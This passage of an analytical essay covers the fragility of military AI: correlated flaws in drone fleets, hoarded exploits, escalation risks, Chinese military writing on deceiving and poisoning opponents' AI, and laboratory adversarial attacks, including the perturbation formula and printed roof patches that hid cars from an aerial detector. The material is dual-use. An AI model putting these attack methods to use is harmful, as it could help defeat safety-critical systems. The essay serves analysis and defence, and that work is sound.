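Military failures also differ from the disaster in the model, which hurts everyone equally. A drone that fails in fog mainly hurts its owner and may help the enemy. If a team gains as much from a rival's failed system as from its own success, and the rest of the two-team example stays the same, the chosen safety level rises from 0.5 to 0.75, because a team that beats its rival gives up the chance that the rival wins and fails. This variant is not in the 2013 paper, and it probably overstates the benefit of a rival's failures.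 Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, warns in *Technology Roulette* (2018) that AI accidents in other countries could harm the United States too. For example, a false alarm in a rival's missile-warning system would endanger the country that the rival thinks is attacking.

Other differences between the model and real programmes point towards less safety. The teams in the model know how safe their systems are, but a real programme manager may know the delivery date much better than the failure rate, and may have moved to another job by the time the system fails. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026) lists overstatement by managers seeking resources among the causes of excessive confidence in new American weapons. In 1966 the secretary of the Army said that engineers had solved all the major problems of Nike-X, a missile defence system. The programme produced one operational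 site, which opened in 1975 and shut within months because of its cost and doubts about whether it would work.

The model therefore makes the first step plausible without telling us how much testing a real army would give up.

Scharre thinks "arms race" is the wrong name for the competition because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He also uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which two or more states raise military spending abnormally fast at the same time, by more than 10 per cent a year after inflation. American military AI research cost about $5 billion in 2020, or 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. Spending on autonomy has grown since then, but Wallace's definition concerns total military spending. The $1.1 trillion that Pentagon officials were working towards in late 2026 would be about 9 per cent more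 than the 2026 request, even before adjusting for inflation.

Scharre still considers the competition dangerous. He calls it a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure, and he fears a "race to the bottom" on safety. His objection to calling it an arms race matters mostly for the remedy. If talk of an arms race encourages rivals to skip tests, officials can reduce the danger by changing how they talk and by visibly spending money on testing, without giving up military AI.

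### When many units share one flaw

Suppose that a force has 100 drones. In one case each drone fails independently with probability 0.05. In the other, all the drones run software with the same flaw, and there is a 0.05 probability that the enemy has found it and can make every drone fail. The expected loss is five drones in both cases, but the risks are very different:

| Outcome | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
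|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 5 drones | 5 drones |
| Chance of losing none | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance of losing more than 10 | About 1% | 5% |
| Chance of losing all 100 | Less than 1 in 10¹³⁰ | 5% |

A commander who expects drones to fail independently can send a few spares. Spares don't help if they have the same flaw that makes the other drones fail. The commander could not tell from an average failure rate whether the failures are independent or come from a shared flaw.

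The 5 per cent figure also understates the danger if the rival decides when to fight. Suppose the rival would attack in every crisis in which it knew about the flaw, and in 10 per cent of the others. It would then know about the flaw in about 34 per cent of the crises in which it attacked.

Buying drones from two suppliers makes an enemy less likely to disable all of them but more likely to disable at least half. Suppose each design has a flaw that the enemy has a 5 per cent chance of finding, independently of the other. If 100 drones share one design, the chance of losing them all is 5 per cent. If 50 use each design, that chance falls to 0.25 per cent, but the chance of losing at least half rises from 5 to 9.75 per cent because the enemy has two flaws to look for. Splitting the order therefore helps if 50 drones are enough for the mission and does harm if it needs more.

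Models from different suppliers may not fail independently. Companies train them on overlapping data with similar methods, and some train new models on the outputs of older ones (distillation). *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models from different providers gave the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, who had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. The programs often failed the same tests, and a majority vote among five of them improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

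*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures how many different attacks it takes to break most of a group of models. One experiment took 20 varied programs that recognise handwritten digits and trained them further on labels produced by a single "teacher" model. It then took fewer attacks to break 85 per cent of the group, although each program was about as hard to attack as before. Testing each program separately would not have revealed the change. The attackers had full access to the models, which a foreign military would rarely have.

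Standardising on one algorithm can still be the better choice. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against relying on a quick analogy with planting a single crop. It finds that using several algorithms has an advantage when the single alternative is only about as good as each of them. A force that replaces one excellent detector with three poor ones may lose more vehicles despite the added variety.

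A shared flaw decides a battle only if the force cannot fight without the affected system. In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, Kunertova (2026) argues that military AI creates no new kind of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks, but that the consequences differ once operations depend on it. She recommends that NATO keep backup systems for passing on information and practice using them.

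This may be the easiest place to break the chain, because a unit can practise with maps and older radios without knowing which flaw the enemy has found. But practice takes time, and backup staff reduce the savings that justified the AI. If 20 people with Maven really can do the targeting work of 2,000, an army will be tempted to reassign the other 1,980, and it could not rebuild the old targeting cell in the first week of a war. Danzig draws a similar lesson from insecure computer networks, where regaining control after becoming dependent has been extremely expensive, perhaps impossible.

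### Keeping an exploit until a crisis

An exploit is a method of using a flaw, and security specialists call it a zero-day if the system's owner does not know about the flaw. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) explains that a zero-day's long-term value depends on secrecy. A rival therefore has a reason to save it for a crisis, but can't test it on the real system without risking discovery. The rival could test it on a copy, but may not know whether the copy has the same data, sensors and safeguards. A careful general would hesitate to start a war that depended on such an exploit, but might use it to improve a plan that could work without it.

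The uncertainty is smaller if the military system builds on a commercial model that the rival can also study. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that building models only for the military would not solve the problem, because attackers can sometimes extract information about a model by observing its outputs. A rival could also plant a flaw. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) discusses how states might use insiders to tamper with the training data or parameters of a competitor's AI project. The paper is about stopping a country from gaining a monopoly on superintelligence, but a spy could use the same method against a truck detector.

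Fast patching is a strong defence at this step. Frequent updates can destroy a stored exploit even if the system's owner never learns about it. Suppose each monthly update has a 10 per cent chance of accidentally removing a given flaw. The flaw would then have only a 28 per cent chance of surviving a year. The rival would have to keep checking whether the exploit still worked, and every check would risk revealing it.

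But the Pentagon cannot always update so quickly. War on the Rocks (2026) reports that a single authorisation to operate can take 12 to 18 months, while commercial models change every few weeks. Old models can also stay in use for a long time. *AI Accidents*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares them with COBOL, a programming language first used in 1960 that airlines and federal agencies still rely on.

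An update can also leave the flaw in place or add another. If engineers train the new model on the old one's outputs, it may inherit the old one's weaknesses. Defence can be automated, but *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that AI agents protecting a network may themselves be open to subversion or poisoning. If every drone receives the same faulty update at once, they will all share its flaw. Sending the update to a few units first would limit the damage but leave the others unprotected for longer.

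### Effects on deterrence and escalation

Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises Thomas Schelling's classic account of deterrence, in which a state combines credible threats with assurances to persuade an opponent against an unwelcome action. The opponent has to find the threat credible. If a rival secretly knows how to disable American drones, Washington may go on believing that the drones deter that rival when they no longer do.

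A rival that knows how to exploit flaws in American military AI cannot easily use that knowledge to deter Washington. It can parade a new missile, but if it describes an exploit, engineers will fix the flaw. Hidden exploits are therefore more useful for fighting a war than for preventing one. They also allow both sides to enter a crisis expecting to win.

Either side may misjudge its own capabilities. Horowitz thinks that people often trust a new technology too much at first, may trust it too little after disappointments, and judge it more accurately with experience. He considers the early period the most dangerous for AI and nuclear stability, because overconfidence increases automation bias. An AI system for detecting missile launches would have the further weakness that engineers would have to train it on simulated attacks, because there is no large dataset of real nuclear attacks. An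 attacker could also be overconfident and start a war relying on an exploit that a recent update had blocked.

Suddenly losing trust in a military system can do as much damage as trusting it too much. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. In *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare*, Scharre (2026) writes that the military effectively took the system offline for the rest of the invasion after the second incident, and thinks the loss of trust did even more harm than the incidents. Iraq had not attacked the system's software, but an enemy who could cause one or two such accidents might get the system's owner to switch off every battery, including those without any fault. Kunertova adds that the complexity of AI systems makes it hard to tell foreign interference from a malfunction, so the owner may not know whether to repair the system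 or retaliate.

*Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* (Wyatt Hoffman and Heeu Millie Kim, 2023) describes three ways failures like these could lead to escalation. First, an operation against an opponent's AI could have unforeseen effects that spread and escalate the conflict by accident. Second, an insecure or badly trained system could give leaders false information and lead them to act without understanding how the other side will see it. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* reports a recent case in which an AI-supported analysis nearly led American forces to board a Chinese commercial ship. Third, leaders could discover during a crisis that someone had compromised an important system. If they thought war was close and were no longer sure that their forces would work or survive, they might escalate deliberately.

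Racing could make such crises harder to manage. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), argue that a race to build AI with general human-level abilities would push risk reduction aside and leave less time for calming crises or negotiating agreements. Battlefield competition creates a similar pressure. If one side lets machines choose targets in order to act faster, the other may remove its own human checks to keep up, even if the machines choose badly. Scharre compares this with automated trading on stock exchanges, where prices can crash within moments. Armies have no equivalent of the regulators who can force a pause in trading.

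Horowitz suggests that worry about AI errors could also make governments use algorithms more cautiously. He expects this especially from states confident in their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. He thinks there is not yet enough evidence to settle the question, because nuclear forces have made so little use of modern AI. Kunertova held a workshop in Washington in which experts considered a fictional attack on the Baltic region by AI-guided drones. They preferred to respond with diplomacy and electronic warfare, and she concludes that targets, damage and casualties matter more for escalation than whether a weapon uses AI. A calm discussion is weak evidence of what leaders would do under attack, but it does count against the idea that AI makes escalation automatic.

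Danzig mainly argues that superiority is not the same as security, because better weapons may deter attacks but deterrence does not prevent accidents. He wants the United States to design systems that recover easily from failure and to help its opponents keep control of theirs. Hoffman and Kim recommend against attacking AI systems where the risk of escalation is high.

These proposals involve some openness, while Kunertova advises NATO to hide how its sensitive AI works so that opponents can't plan around it. The two aims are partly compatible, because a state could describe how it tests its systems, as Scharre suggests, without revealing the models or the flaws it found. A rival would still have to decide whether to believe that description.

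### The case for speed

Delay in adopting new technology can also be a vulnerability. Horowitz gives the example of the American Civil War, when leading Union generals distrusted breech-loading and repeating rifles and preferred the familiar muzzle-loaders. The delay probably hurt the Union Army's performance. Scharre worries about rushed testing, but he wrote in 2026 that the Pentagon needed to adopt AI faster. He blames the slow pace on bureaucracy, purchasing rules and military cultures that resist change, and says that the work of making AI trustworthy "will need to catch up".

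But the rifles were already a mature technology when the war began, and rejecting a weapon that works has different consequences from finishing the tests on one that might not.

A simple calculation can compare the risk of delay with the risk of fielding a fragile system. Suppose that extra testing takes six months and the system then serves for nine and a half years, with the same chance of war each year. The force would lack the system if war came during testing, but the whole fleet would be less likely to fail in a later war. If a failed fleet is no worse than having no fleet, the extra testing is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of that failure by more than about 5 percentage points (0.5 divided by 9.5).

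Dependence on the system lowers this threshold. If the force has given up its older methods, so that a failure does twice as much harm as the system did good, a reduction of 2.6 points is enough. Fast patching raises the threshold, because engineers might have removed the flaw soon after fielding anyway. If leaders expect war within six months, fielding a flawed system now may be the safer choice. The case for speed is therefore strongest when war seems close, the system is easy to fix and units can still fight without it.

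A fair comparison must also include the errors of the people AI would replace. Tired or frightened soldiers make fatal mistakes, and Horowitz thinks algorithms might prevent some of them. But in tests with an Army corps in 2024, the AI system Maven did worse than human analysts. It identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the analysts, according to War on the Rocks, which found no newer public figures.

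An AI system with a lower average error rate can still be the riskier choice. If 100 human crews each had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, a force would expect to lose ten of them. Replacing them with 100 drones that share one flaw, which has a 5 per cent chance of disabling them all, would halve the expected loss to five but could leave the force with no working drones. Human forces also have shared weaknesses. An enemy who has studied their training manual may be able to fool many units with the same trick.

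People can sometimes notice an error even when their equipment gives a clear answer. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated an American nuclear attack, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. This check works only if the person has some reason to doubt the system. Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018) describes a hypothetical coding error that makes a system confuse training ammunition with live rounds. The person in charge would find out only after giving the order to fire.

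## What Chinese military documents say about using and attacking AI

A rival has to study American AI before it can exploit its flaws. China is the rival Washington has most in mind, and its People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes a great deal about the subject in its own newspapers and academic journals. It also posts thousands of purchase requests online. An article shows what an officer thinks or what an editor wants soldiers to read, and a purchase request shows that a unit was willing to spend money, but neither is evidence that a technology works.

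### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese leaders describe the modernization of the PLA in three steps, as *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) explains. Mechanization gives the PLA modern weapons in large numbers. Informatization connects the weapons and turns what they record into digital data. Intelligentization adds AI to handle more data than people can manage, speed up decisions and run some of the weapons. Xi Jinping named the three steps together in 2020, with the aim of a "world-class" force by the middle of the century.

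Chinese writers expect intelligentized warfare to follow informatized warfare. According to a February 2020 article in PLA Daily, the army's official newspaper, informatized war has people in the loop and depends mainly on their intelligence, while intelligentized war has "data in the loop", so the two sides compete first for control of data.

Speed is the other main theme. A later article in PLA Daily (2021) claims that the cycle from observing a target to acting on it took about three days in the 1991 Gulf War, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. In Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, drones found and struck targets almost at once. These figures are doubtful as measurements because a campaign has no single cycle time, but they explain why the writers conclude that decisions based only on a commander's experience are now too slow.

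Not every Chinese author expects AI to revolutionize war. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) reports that PLA writers thought this depended on how far the technology developed. They expected AI and human officers to share command decisions, each making up for the other's weaknesses. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, two Beijing academics, are more cautious in *The Impact of AI Technology on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance* (2020). They call current AI a tool that processes data according to explicit rules. They expect it to improve individual units, loosen the structure of forces and speed up decisions, but they think war would still be informatized, with smarter units. They also think AI would strengthen great powers' conventional deterrence without upsetting nuclear stability.

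Researchers disagree about how official the concept of intelligentized warfare is. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, describes the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a book from China's National Defense University, as a decisive turn in doctrine. But Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, writes that the PLA has issued no official guidance on how it would fight such a war and deliberately keeps the definitions vague.

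### What the PLA asked companies to build

Purchase requests are more concrete than theory. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The researchers selected them from a larger set of procurement documents, mainly announcements, notices of planned purchases, requests for quotations and open tenders. They used a list of keywords and a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, which classified the documents using a standard prompt. The same model translated the selected requests and extracted the main details. The researchers then read a large subset themselves, referring to the Chinese text. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and left most requests for robots, autonomous vehicles, chips and satellites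 to later papers.

The researchers define AI-related requests broadly. They include requests for hardware that "may incorporate or enable" AI and for collecting, processing or labelling data, so an order for cameras could count. The total of 9,000 is better evidence of how widely the PLA is looking than of how many AI systems it wants. The researchers give no totals for each use because many requests were vague or covered several tasks. Outsiders cannot easily check the examples, since the requests are no longer online and the study omits references to them.

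The requests for decision support range from world politics to single targets. Some systems would search the web, including news and social media, to forecast unrest, political tension and natural disasters. One would sort events by time, place and circumstances and predict how they would develop. Another would automatically match intelligence from several sources by target location, and a third would control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA has a special reason to want such software, because it doubts its own officers' judgement. That could make automation bias worse, because officers are not in a good position to overrule software that their superiors bought to make up for their weaknesses.

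Many requests concern data fusion, or combining the output of different sensors. The simplest would use AI to clean up a weak signal from one sensor. More ambitious ones would merge images from drone cameras, thermal imagers and satellites, some of them foreign-owned, to track several moving objects. Many requests also involve the sea. The PLA asked for software to recognise submarines from sonar data, map the ocean's normal noise and predict underwater temperatures, which affect how sound travels. This software would help it find American submarines, which it has trouble detecting.

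The requests about deception mostly concern deceiving people. One unit wanted a system for producing deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people, with a searchable library of fake material and text in at least ten languages. Another wanted four models for detecting deepfakes and three datasets for testing them. A few requests concern deceiving machines, but these seek defences against it, such as software that recognises camouflaged soldiers or face recognition that a disguise cannot fool.

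None of the requests that the CSET researchers describe is for a way to poison an opponent's training data or make its recognition software fail. The closest are for tools to interfere with satellite signals and for a library of algorithms for disrupting communications. These could cut an AI system off from its data, but they would also disrupt ordinary radio communications. The lack of requests aimed specifically at AI is only weak evidence that the PLA has no such projects, because open procurement leaves out secret programmes and an army planning to corrupt a rival's data would have good reason not to advertise for help.

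A request also doesn't show that the PLA received a working system. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests prototypes, and the researchers don't know which projects succeeded. Two of the researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, use the same material in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* to argue for tighter limits on chip exports. That gives them a reason to stress how much the PLA is doing, though it doesn't discredit the data.

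The Pentagon has an even clearer interest, because it writes its reports on China's military for Congress, which sets its budget. Probasco and colleagues note that the 2022 report described "system destruction" as probably the PLA's main theory of war. This means paralysing an opponent by striking its communications, sensors and command systems. The 2024 report added that the PLA's core concept includes using AI to find weak points in such systems. If this is right, the PLA has a reason to attack a network like Maven whether or not it knows how to fool the models inside. The Pentagon has intelligence that outside researchers lack, but readers cannot check the secret part of its evidence.

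Chinese companies have a similar motive to exaggerate. During the war with Iran, MizarVision, a firm in Hangzhou, advertised that its AI had found American equipment and tracked aircraft carriers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence 'exposing' U.S. forces*. A person familiar with its platform said it analysed public Western satellite pictures and did not have real-time access to them. Another firm, Jing'an Technology, published what it claimed was radio traffic between two American stealth bombers, but American officials were sceptical, and the firm later deleted the recording. MizarVision also said it had followed the American build-up for months before the operation to capture Venezuela's president, but some analysts pointed out that the operation had taken Beijing by surprise.

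### Plans to deceive an opponent's AI

Evidence on counter-AI comes mainly from military writing. An article in PLA Daily (May 2020) warned that algorithms built on large amounts of data were still fragile when that data was poisoned. It added that breaking into a potential enemy's systems is normal in war. It also called competition in military AI a prisoner's dilemma, because no great power would risk falling behind, even if the technology was not yet robust. *Racing to the Precipice* models much the same fear mathematically.

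By 2025 the newspaper was printing advice on how to attack. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025), by Peter W. Singer and Tye Graham, summarises an article of that May, which divides counter-AI operations by what they hit:

- Attacks on data feed the opponent junk or corrupted examples. They also include coatings and transmitters that make one vehicle look like another to radar, cameras and heat sensors, and even imitate its engine vibration.
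- Attacks on algorithms use crafted inputs and logical tricks to exploit a model's weak points, for instance by sending it on fruitless searches.
- Attacks on computing power destroy data centres and links with weapons or cyberattacks, or flood the area with electromagnetic noise so that the opponent's computers waste their capacity on it.

The article advises attacking all three at once. A 2024 study by PLA researchers lists some of the techniques, including data pollution, adversarial attacks and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model. But compiling such a list does not require much inside knowledge, and the NSCAI published a similar one in its 2021 report.

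In an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, the Red Force commander set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of troops and units. The Blue Force's sensors and AI-assisted targeting identified the decoys as targets. Blue fired on them and appeared to destroy Red's artillery, but the firing gave away Blue's own positions. Blue had lost more than half of its fire units by the time the organisers stopped the exercise.

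This exercise is better evidence than an article because soldiers carried it out against an opponent who was trying to win. It also links the error to a result on the battlefield. But the opponent was Chinese and used Chinese equipment, and the published account does not separate the software's mistakes from those of the sensors and the people who used them. Decoy guns fooled human observers long before AI, so the organisers would have had to repeat the exercise with Blue's AI switched off to learn whether it made Blue easier to fool.

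Other examples concern resisting deception. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment mixed real and fake targets in its training, so that pilots had to tell them apart. A 2024 Chinese study worked out how underwater drones could ignore acoustic decoys while attacking a ship. Chinese companies sell products both for deceiving an enemy and for resisting deception, according to Defense One. JX Gauss offers full-size inflatable radar vehicles with parts that move by remote control, and Huaqin Technology sells camouflage against radar, infrared and visual sensors. RealAI makes software that automatically generates inputs to fool a model, so that the model's owner can test how well it resists them.

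RealAI's product would also help an attacker practise, and research can likewise serve both defence and attack. Zhang's *Google AI expert warns of 'data poisoning'* describes a Chinese team that proposed a better defence against poisoned data. Designing such a defence requires understanding the attack, but the work doesn't show that the team wants to attack anyone or has any connection with the PLA.

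The PLA is clearly interested in counter-AI, by its own statements, and some of its researchers are studying the methods, but there is little public evidence of what it can do. That evidence consists mostly of decoys and camouflage, which also work on people. Defense One gives no example of the PLA poisoning a foreign military model or making one fail with a crafted input. The article also draws on commentary, exercises and sales catalogues from different years, which in a short piece can look like one coordinated programme. Forecasts add little to the evidence. Pei Shuai and Shi Haiming (2026), of the PLA's National Defense University, wrote that contests between algorithms would become more prominent, but they were describing a worldwide trend.

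### Doubts about China's own AI

The same literature also contains many worries about Chinese systems. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 about AI and future war, and 59 discussed obstacles to developing or fielding the technology. PLA officers or researchers wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote most of the rest. Bresnick counted some recommendations as signs of weakness, because open criticism of the PLA can hurt a career. That is reasonable, but it may overstate the doubts, since an author can ask for better sensors without thinking the present ones are bad.

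The problem most specific to China is a shortage of good training data. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training models. Exercises are smaller and less intense than real fighting, so a model that learned from them would face distribution shift in war. Some authors point out that even battle data would be hard to label, because enemy deception leaves analysts unsure what the sensors detected. Experts from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military still kept some records on paper and seldom digitised them. Proposed remedies include simulated data, methods that learn from few examples and help from commercial companies.

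Many authors also distrust the models. They write that officers cannot see why a model recommends something, that it may not cope with a changing battlefield, and that adversarial examples can deceive it. Some fear that an opponent could contaminate the training data or tamper with the algorithms. They argue that a force with more data also has more to protect. They expect camouflage and false targets, which the Red commander used at Zhurihe, to fool their own sensors.

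Networks are another weak point. Drones produce more video than military links can carry, jamming can cut the connection to ground stations, and communication under water is very limited. Swarms add to the problem because every drone must keep exchanging data with the others. Some authors recommend more autonomy, which would reduce the risk from lost communications but increase the risk from failures of the AI model.

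The Chinese complaints about testing resemble the American ones. The experts say that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it may meet, that trials are expensive and that China lacks common standards for them. Some want to test each drone alone and then in a swarm, because drones that work individually may fail when combined. Chinese engineers see a similar gap in civilian systems. Li Mohan, Xu Yixiao and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Resilience*, write that evaluations of AI in critical infrastructure lack realistic scenarios and that researchers pay too little attention to the resilience of large models.

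More recent military writing still raises these concerns. Wang and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals with links to the PLA. PLA writers worried about scarce data, inadequate algorithms, hidden backdoors and commanders who know too little about AI. They also feared "information cocoons" as a new source of bad decisions. The RAND researchers warn that journal articles may not reflect what units actually do, so the PLA's ambitions and problems may both differ from those described.

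They also found little discussion of escalation or of AI escaping human control, and suggest that these may be blind spots. Bresnick, however, found plenty of concern about escalation. His search terms probably explain part of the difference, because they paired AI with words such as "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability" and so favoured authors who think about these risks. But the newspaper has printed such warnings too. In the May 2020 article, the writer feared that faster decisions would tempt states to strike first. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi 2025), a study of about 370 PLA Daily articles from 2023, lists unintended escalation and loss of human control among the risks their writers acknowledge.

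Some PLA writers want to prepare officers for bad advice from machines. In April 2025, according to Defense One, PLA Daily warned that commanders could become dependent on technology. It recommended adding deception to simulations and holding war games in which officers practise overruling a mistaken system. In 2024, Lieutenant General He Lei argued that decisions about life and death must stay with people. It is not known how often units hold such war games or how often officers catch the system's mistakes.

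Fragility is therefore a problem for both countries, and each side tends to think the other is doing better. Most of the experts in Bresnick's sample believed the United States was ahead, and he told the Lawfare podcast that they also worried the gap might be widening. Chai and Hsieh (2024), writing from Taiwan in *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization*, judge that China cannot catch up in the short term, partly because of American restrictions on technology. They expect the PLA to compensate by concentrating on particular kinds of combat or using existing equipment in new ways. Using cheap decoys against expensive American sensors would fit that approach.

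China's opponents are also thinking about attacks on its AI. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the American military academy, argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the data of rival systems. In *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, published in a Taiwanese navy journal, Zhang Zhiwei describes PLA decision software that he believes can fill gaps in its sensor data and so locate forces that Taiwan has hidden. He wants Taiwan's navy to pollute that software's data and set traps for it.

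## Laboratory attacks on machine-learning systems

Whether or not the PLA can carry out the attacks its writers recommend, researchers have been attacking machine-learning models in laboratories for more than ten years and publishing their success rates. The rates depend heavily on what the researchers let the attacker know and do.

### Why a small change can mislead a model

The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. For black-and-white images of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, the model has 10,000 weights, one per pixel. It classifies an image as a truck if the score is above zero. Making a pixel brighter raises the score if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative.

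Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out what happens if someone changes every pixel slightly in the most harmful direction. To hide a truck, the attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by the size of the change times the absolute weight (the weight without its sign), and no change cancels another. The total is:

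shift in score = change per input × mean absolute weight × number of inputs

With a change of 0.01, a mean absolute weight of 0.02 and 10,000 inputs, the score shifts by 2, which is enough to turn +1 into −1. If the model converts scores into probabilities in the usual way, its estimated probability that the image shows a truck drops from 73 to 27 per cent. An ordinary image file has 256 levels of brightness, so a change of 0.01 is two or three levels, which few people would notice.

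Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each pixel became lighter or darker by 0.01 at random, most of the effects would cancel and the typical shift would be about 0.02 (assuming weights of similar size), a hundredth of the shift caused by the deliberate change. A detector can therefore work well with a grainy camera and still fail when an opponent alters the image deliberately.

Deep networks, which have many layers, are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they are close enough for the same attack to work, because engineers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. The attacker can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error, even though there is no single weight per pixel to look up. In their tests, a network that read handwritten digits got 89.4 per cent of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence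 of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. The changes to the digits were visible, at up to a quarter of the brightness range, but people could still read them. A change too small to see made a well-known photo classifier give a wrong label.

Later tests cast doubt on the linear explanation of the attack, though not on the attack itself. Many deep networks divide their possible inputs into regions and behave like a linear model within each one. The explanation assumes that an image and its altered version lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that a line in the attack direction crosses more region boundaries than a line in a random direction. The formula, which is exact for a linear model, is therefore only a rough guide to a deep network.

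One defence is adversarial training, in which engineers generate altered images during training and teach the model to label them correctly. It cut the digit network's error rate on altered images from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training with random noise left the rate at 86 to 90 per cent, so adding blurred and grainy pictures to a training set is no substitute. But when the adversarially trained network mislabelled an altered image, its average confidence in the wrong answer was 81.4 per cent. The researchers also tested the network with the same kind of attack they had used to train it.

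Images altered to fool one model can also fool another. Those made to fool the hardened network caused an error rate of 40.9 per cent in the original one. An attacker without access to the real model may therefore be able to develop such images on a substitute.

### Printed patterns seen from the air

An enemy normally can't edit the pixels inside a drone's camera. He has to put a pattern in front of the camera, and it has to survive printing, daylight and the camera's processing. Researchers therefore use patches, which cover only part of the scene but change that part a lot.

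Du, Chen and colleagues at two Australian universities ran one of the first such experiments with real vehicles filmed from above, described in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021). They assumed the attacker knew everything about the detector, a version of the widely used YOLOv3 that they had trained on overhead pictures of cars. They printed a poster of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for the car's roof and three strips, each 3.2 metres long, to lay around the car. They then filmed a street from 40 metres up in a building and a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

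The detector gives each possible object a score between 0 and 1. The table shows how much of a car's normal score remained with the pattern in place:

| Scene and pattern | Grey car | White car | Blue car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, roof poster, parked in sun | 25% | 29% | not tested |
| Street, roof poster, parked in shade | 26% | 20% | not tested |
| Street, roof poster, moving | 34% | 29% | not tested |
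| Street, strips around car, parked in sun | 43% | 75% | not tested |
| Car park, roof poster, parked in sun | 51% | 75% | not tested |
| Car park, roof poster, parked in shade | not tested | not tested | 21% |

The patterns removed between 25 and 80 per cent of the score. In the street, shade made the poster more effective on the white car but made no difference on the grey one. In the car park, the team filmed different cars in different light, so the results cannot separate the effect of the car from that of the light. They cannot isolate the effect of distance either, because the scene, the camera and the pattern changed along with the height. The team prepared the patterns for rotations of up to 20 degrees, but a drone may approach a vehicle from any direction.

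Lowering a car's detection score hides the car only if the score falls below the detector's threshold for reporting an object. Two cars in the car park scored above 0.9 without posters and 0.315 and 0.396 with them. A detector would have missed both cars at a threshold of 0.5 and found both at 0.3, but the lower threshold would also have caused more false alarms elsewhere.

Any large poster confuses a detector to some extent. When Du and colleagues digitally pasted patterns into photographs, random patterns lowered the detector's scores by 22 to 51 per cent, compared with 71 to 88 per cent for the best of the designed ones. They did not film real cars with random posters, so part of the drop in the table may come simply from covering the roof. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports similar results from new digital tests.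 The detector's accuracy was 56.2 out of 100 without a pattern, 20.0 with a random pattern on each roof and 6.0 with a designed one. Simulated snow, rain and fog made most of the patterns somewhat less effective, but also reduced the detector's accuracy without any pattern to 34.2.

A Chinese university team got much stronger results on a much smaller scale. In *CBA*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) photographed 18 model aircraft (1:400) on printed backgrounds and tested 20 detectors. When they tested each detector on a background designed to fool it, at least ten found no aircraft. A background designed to fool one detector also hid every aircraft from seven others, but one designed to fool an old, weak detector had little effect on stronger ones.

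Lian and colleagues also changed the light and the camera angle, and report that no aircraft scored above 0.2. They show this in pictures but give no success rates. The attack would also be hard to use at full size, because a 10-centimetre model at this scale represents a 40-metre airliner. The real aircraft would need a printed surface more than 40 metres long and would lose its protection as soon as it taxied away.

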